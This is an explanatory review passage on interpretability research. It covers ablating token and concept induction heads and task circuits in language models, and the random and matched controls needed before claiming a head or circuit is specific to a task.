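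| Task | Token induction heads removed | Concept induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little affected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little affected | Large drop |
| Copying English words | Little affected | Little affected |
| Capitalising words | Little affected | Little affected |

When Feucht and colleagues removed concept heads, performance on translation and random-token copying differed most with about 80 of the model's 1,024 heads removed. They removed equal numbers of each kind of head, so each set is a size-matched control for the other, and general damage can't explain why the losses fall on different tasks.

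The drop in translation is stronger evidence than the drop in copying random tokens, because the concept score involves no translation, synonyms or antonyms. The token score already measures how well a head copies random tokens, so it is unsurprising that removing the highest-scoring heads stops a model from copying them.

Models can still copy English words when either kind of head is ablated alone, so Feucht and colleagues infer that either kind is enough for this task. This would be another case of redundancy, but they don't report ablating both kinds together, which would test it.

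Feucht and colleagues also looked at what the damaged models wrote. With 32 token induction heads ablated, Llama-2-7b reworded a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly, turning "in many cases" into "many times". Llama-3-8b replaced a short Python loop with an equivalent one-line version. The researchers compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a patient may read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

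These outputs are examples, and nobody has counted how often such outputs occur. Feucht and colleagues chose to ablate 32 heads because that was enough to make the models paraphrase without stopping them from copying altogether. With 32 heads ablated, Pythia-6.9b's output differed so much from the original that they also tried 16. Of the four models, only Llama-3-8b produced rewritten code that was equivalent to the original.

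### Where the separation is incomplete

In all four models, removing concept heads harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms much more than verbatim tasks. The effects of removing token heads were less consistent. In Pythia-6.9b, it also damaged the tasks that depend on meaning. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the two functions may be partly fused because Pythia was trained on far less text than the other models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also reduced random-token copying, and capitalisation in Llama-3-8b seemed to use both kinds of head.

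Some heads appear to act as both token heads and concept heads. L11H2 in Llama-2-7b has the third-highest token score, but it also attends to the ends of words. Ablating concept heads also harmed translation less when every word was a single token, possibly because token heads can then help. The distinction between the two kinds of head is therefore useful in the Llama models, though their roles overlap somewhat.

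The ablations don't show what the concept heads contribute to translation. Removing function vector heads, which encode the task, also reduces accuracy on these lists, and in both Llama models the head with the highest concept score also has the highest function vector score. A drop in translation accuracy could therefore mean that the model has lost the word, the instruction to translate it, or both.

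Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them where it was translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote "child" in Chinese. The concept heads evidently carry word meanings, which a single shared setting for how literally to copy could not do. In another experiment, they moved the outputs of function vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, and the model translated the German word into English. This switch did not work for every pair of languages.

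### Removing another task's circuit

Li and Subramani tested specificity more broadly, on circuits of heads and MLPs across five models and six tasks. The models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. The tasks were addition, true-or-false logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easier and harder school science questions.

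For each of 1,000 examples per task, an automatic method estimated how much every head and MLP contributed to the answer. Li and Subramani kept the top 10% for each example, and a component entered the task's circuit if it appeared in at least half the examples. They then zeroed the whole circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Their main measure is

specificity gap = drop on a task without its own circuit − average drop on that task without each of the other five circuits

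If addition loses 60 points when the addition circuit is ablated and an average of 58 when the other circuits are, the gap is 2 points. The table gives the average gap across all models and tasks for two methods of finding circuits, EAP-IG and RelP, which both use gradients to approximate the effect of patching each component.

| Parts of the circuit | Discovery method | Gap with zero ablation | Gap with mean ablation |
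|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs did hardly more damage than removing another task's circuit. The small gap for RelP came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1 points. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation showed the same pattern, so the lack of specificity isn't a side effect of replacing activations with zeros.

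The circuits depended more on the method than on the task. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared an average of 56% of their combined components, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23%.

### The random control and the MLPs

Li and Subramani also compared each circuit with a random set of components from outside the circuit, matched to it in size and in its mix of heads and MLPs. The mix matters because an MLP is a much larger part of the model than a head, so removing a random set of mostly heads would do too little damage for a fair comparison. Removing the EAP-IG circuits reduced accuracy more than removing the random sets did, by an average of 56% of the intact accuracy. For RelP, the average difference was 11%. If removing a circuit does little more damage than removing random components, the circuit can hardly be specific to a task, so the RelP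 gap is less informative.

The published counts suggest that this control can't have matched every circuit. The EAP-IG circuit for addition in Llama 3.2 3B contains all 28 of the model's MLPs, which leaves none for a random set drawn from outside it. Those in the Gemma models consist almost entirely of MLPs, so they leave very few. Part of the extra damage may therefore come from losing so many MLPs, regardless of which ones they are.

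This also helps explain the tiny EAP-IG gap. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuit for each of the six tasks contains more than half of the model's MLPs. Removing that many makes the model do badly at almost anything, and once accuracy is close to its floor, the measure can't show which circuit's removal does more harm.

The neuron results fit this explanation. The neuron circuits contain parts of MLPs and no heads, and they make up a much smaller share of the model, averaging 2,242 of 239,616 neurons (about 1%) in Gemma 2 2B under EAP-IG. When Li and Subramani built the circuits from each example's top 30% of neurons instead of its top 10%, the average EAP-IG gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. The contrast with whole components may therefore depend on how much of the model each ablation removes as well as on the size of the units it removes.

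A neuron circuit can be specific to one task because it omits most of what the model uses. In the median case, a task's EAP-IG circuit contained only 3.9% of the neurons that were important on any one example, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLPs. Removing the neuron circuit for the name task did not change accuracy on that task.

### Shared heads in Llama 3.2 3B

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLPs and only three were heads. Li and Subramani ran 16 prompts per task and recorded where each head attended from the last position.

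- L4H10 gave 76% of its attention to the marker that opens the text and 10% to the body of the prompt. Researchers call such a head an attention sink.
- L15H18 gave 74% to the body of the prompt, more than 99.9% of the model's heads did. It attended to digits in addition, to "true" and "false" in logic, and to names in the name task.
- L9H21 divided its attention about equally between the opening marker and the body. On multiple-choice questions, it attended to the answer labels more than most heads did.

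The last two seem to pick out whatever the current task is about, which would make them useful for many tasks rather than specific to one. The evidence consists only of attention patterns, and Li and Subramani call it preliminary.

These results need not conflict with those of Feucht and colleagues, who removed only heads and chose them by what the heads copy. Li and Subramani selected everything that mattered for a task, including whatever all tasks need. A search for differences between tasks, such as contrastive gating, is more likely to find specialised heads.

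However, one of Li and Subramani's experiments suggests that shared MLPs don't explain all the damage to other tasks. They split pairs of circuits into a shared part and parts exclusive to one task, and found that most of the heads were in the exclusive parts. Removing a task's exclusive part generally harmed other tasks at least as much as its own. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive part reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by an average of 25% on the other tasks. For three of the tasks, removing the exclusive part did little more damage than removing random components, so some of those heads may have been included in the circuits because of estimation errors.

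### Controls for a claim of specificity

Removing randomly chosen heads is the most basic control. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) ablated eight or nine previous-token heads in each of three models and measured how often each model correctly continued a repeated sequence.

| Model | Intact | Previous-token heads removed | Matched random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
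| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Removing random heads from OLMoE caused most of the drop that removing its previous-token heads did, so its result is poor evidence that those heads are special. Without the last column, OLMoE would look much like Pythia. The intact models' scores are also all very low, and OLMo's more than doubled after it lost random heads. A claim based on such small numbers needs many random draws to show how much the result varies.

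Researchers must decide which heads can be included in the random control set. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) excluded the 300 heads with the highest induction scores, which keeps weaker induction heads out of the control. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how Pythia-14M handles words with several meanings, instead ablated other heads in the same layer as the target heads. This prevents a difference in depth from being mistaken for a difference in function. A study could apply both restrictions if the layer has enough heads.

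Removing the same number of random heads is not guaranteed to do the same amount of damage as removing the target heads. If the target heads matter more for predicting text in general, removing them will hurt many tasks more than removing random heads will. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends controls that worsen general text prediction by the same amount, and ablations of several sizes. If accuracy on the target task falls much further than it does under such a control, general damage can't fully explain the drop.

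The control tasks need to share the target task's incidental demands. To claim that a head serves translation, a researcher should test it on copying from lists with the same layout, as Feucht and colleagues did. The score on a control task must also be able to show damage. Gemma 2 2B Instruct answered only 57% of Li and Subramani's true-or-false logic questions correctly, when guessing would give about 50%, so its accuracy had little room to fall. All five models scored 100% on the name task, where an ablation could greatly reduce a model's preference for the right name without changing its accuracy.

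Showing that heads serve a particular function also requires testing them on a second task that uses it. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble the speech of people with a particular language disorder. It ran the search separately on two speaking tasks, one about Cinderella and one about a sandwich. The sets found on the two tasks often shared heads, but in all seven pairs that did, removing only the shared heads failed to produce the target disorder on either task. Removing both sets together mostly turned the answers into scrambled text. Each set had the intended effect on the task used to find it, but that does not show that its heads serve a general language function.
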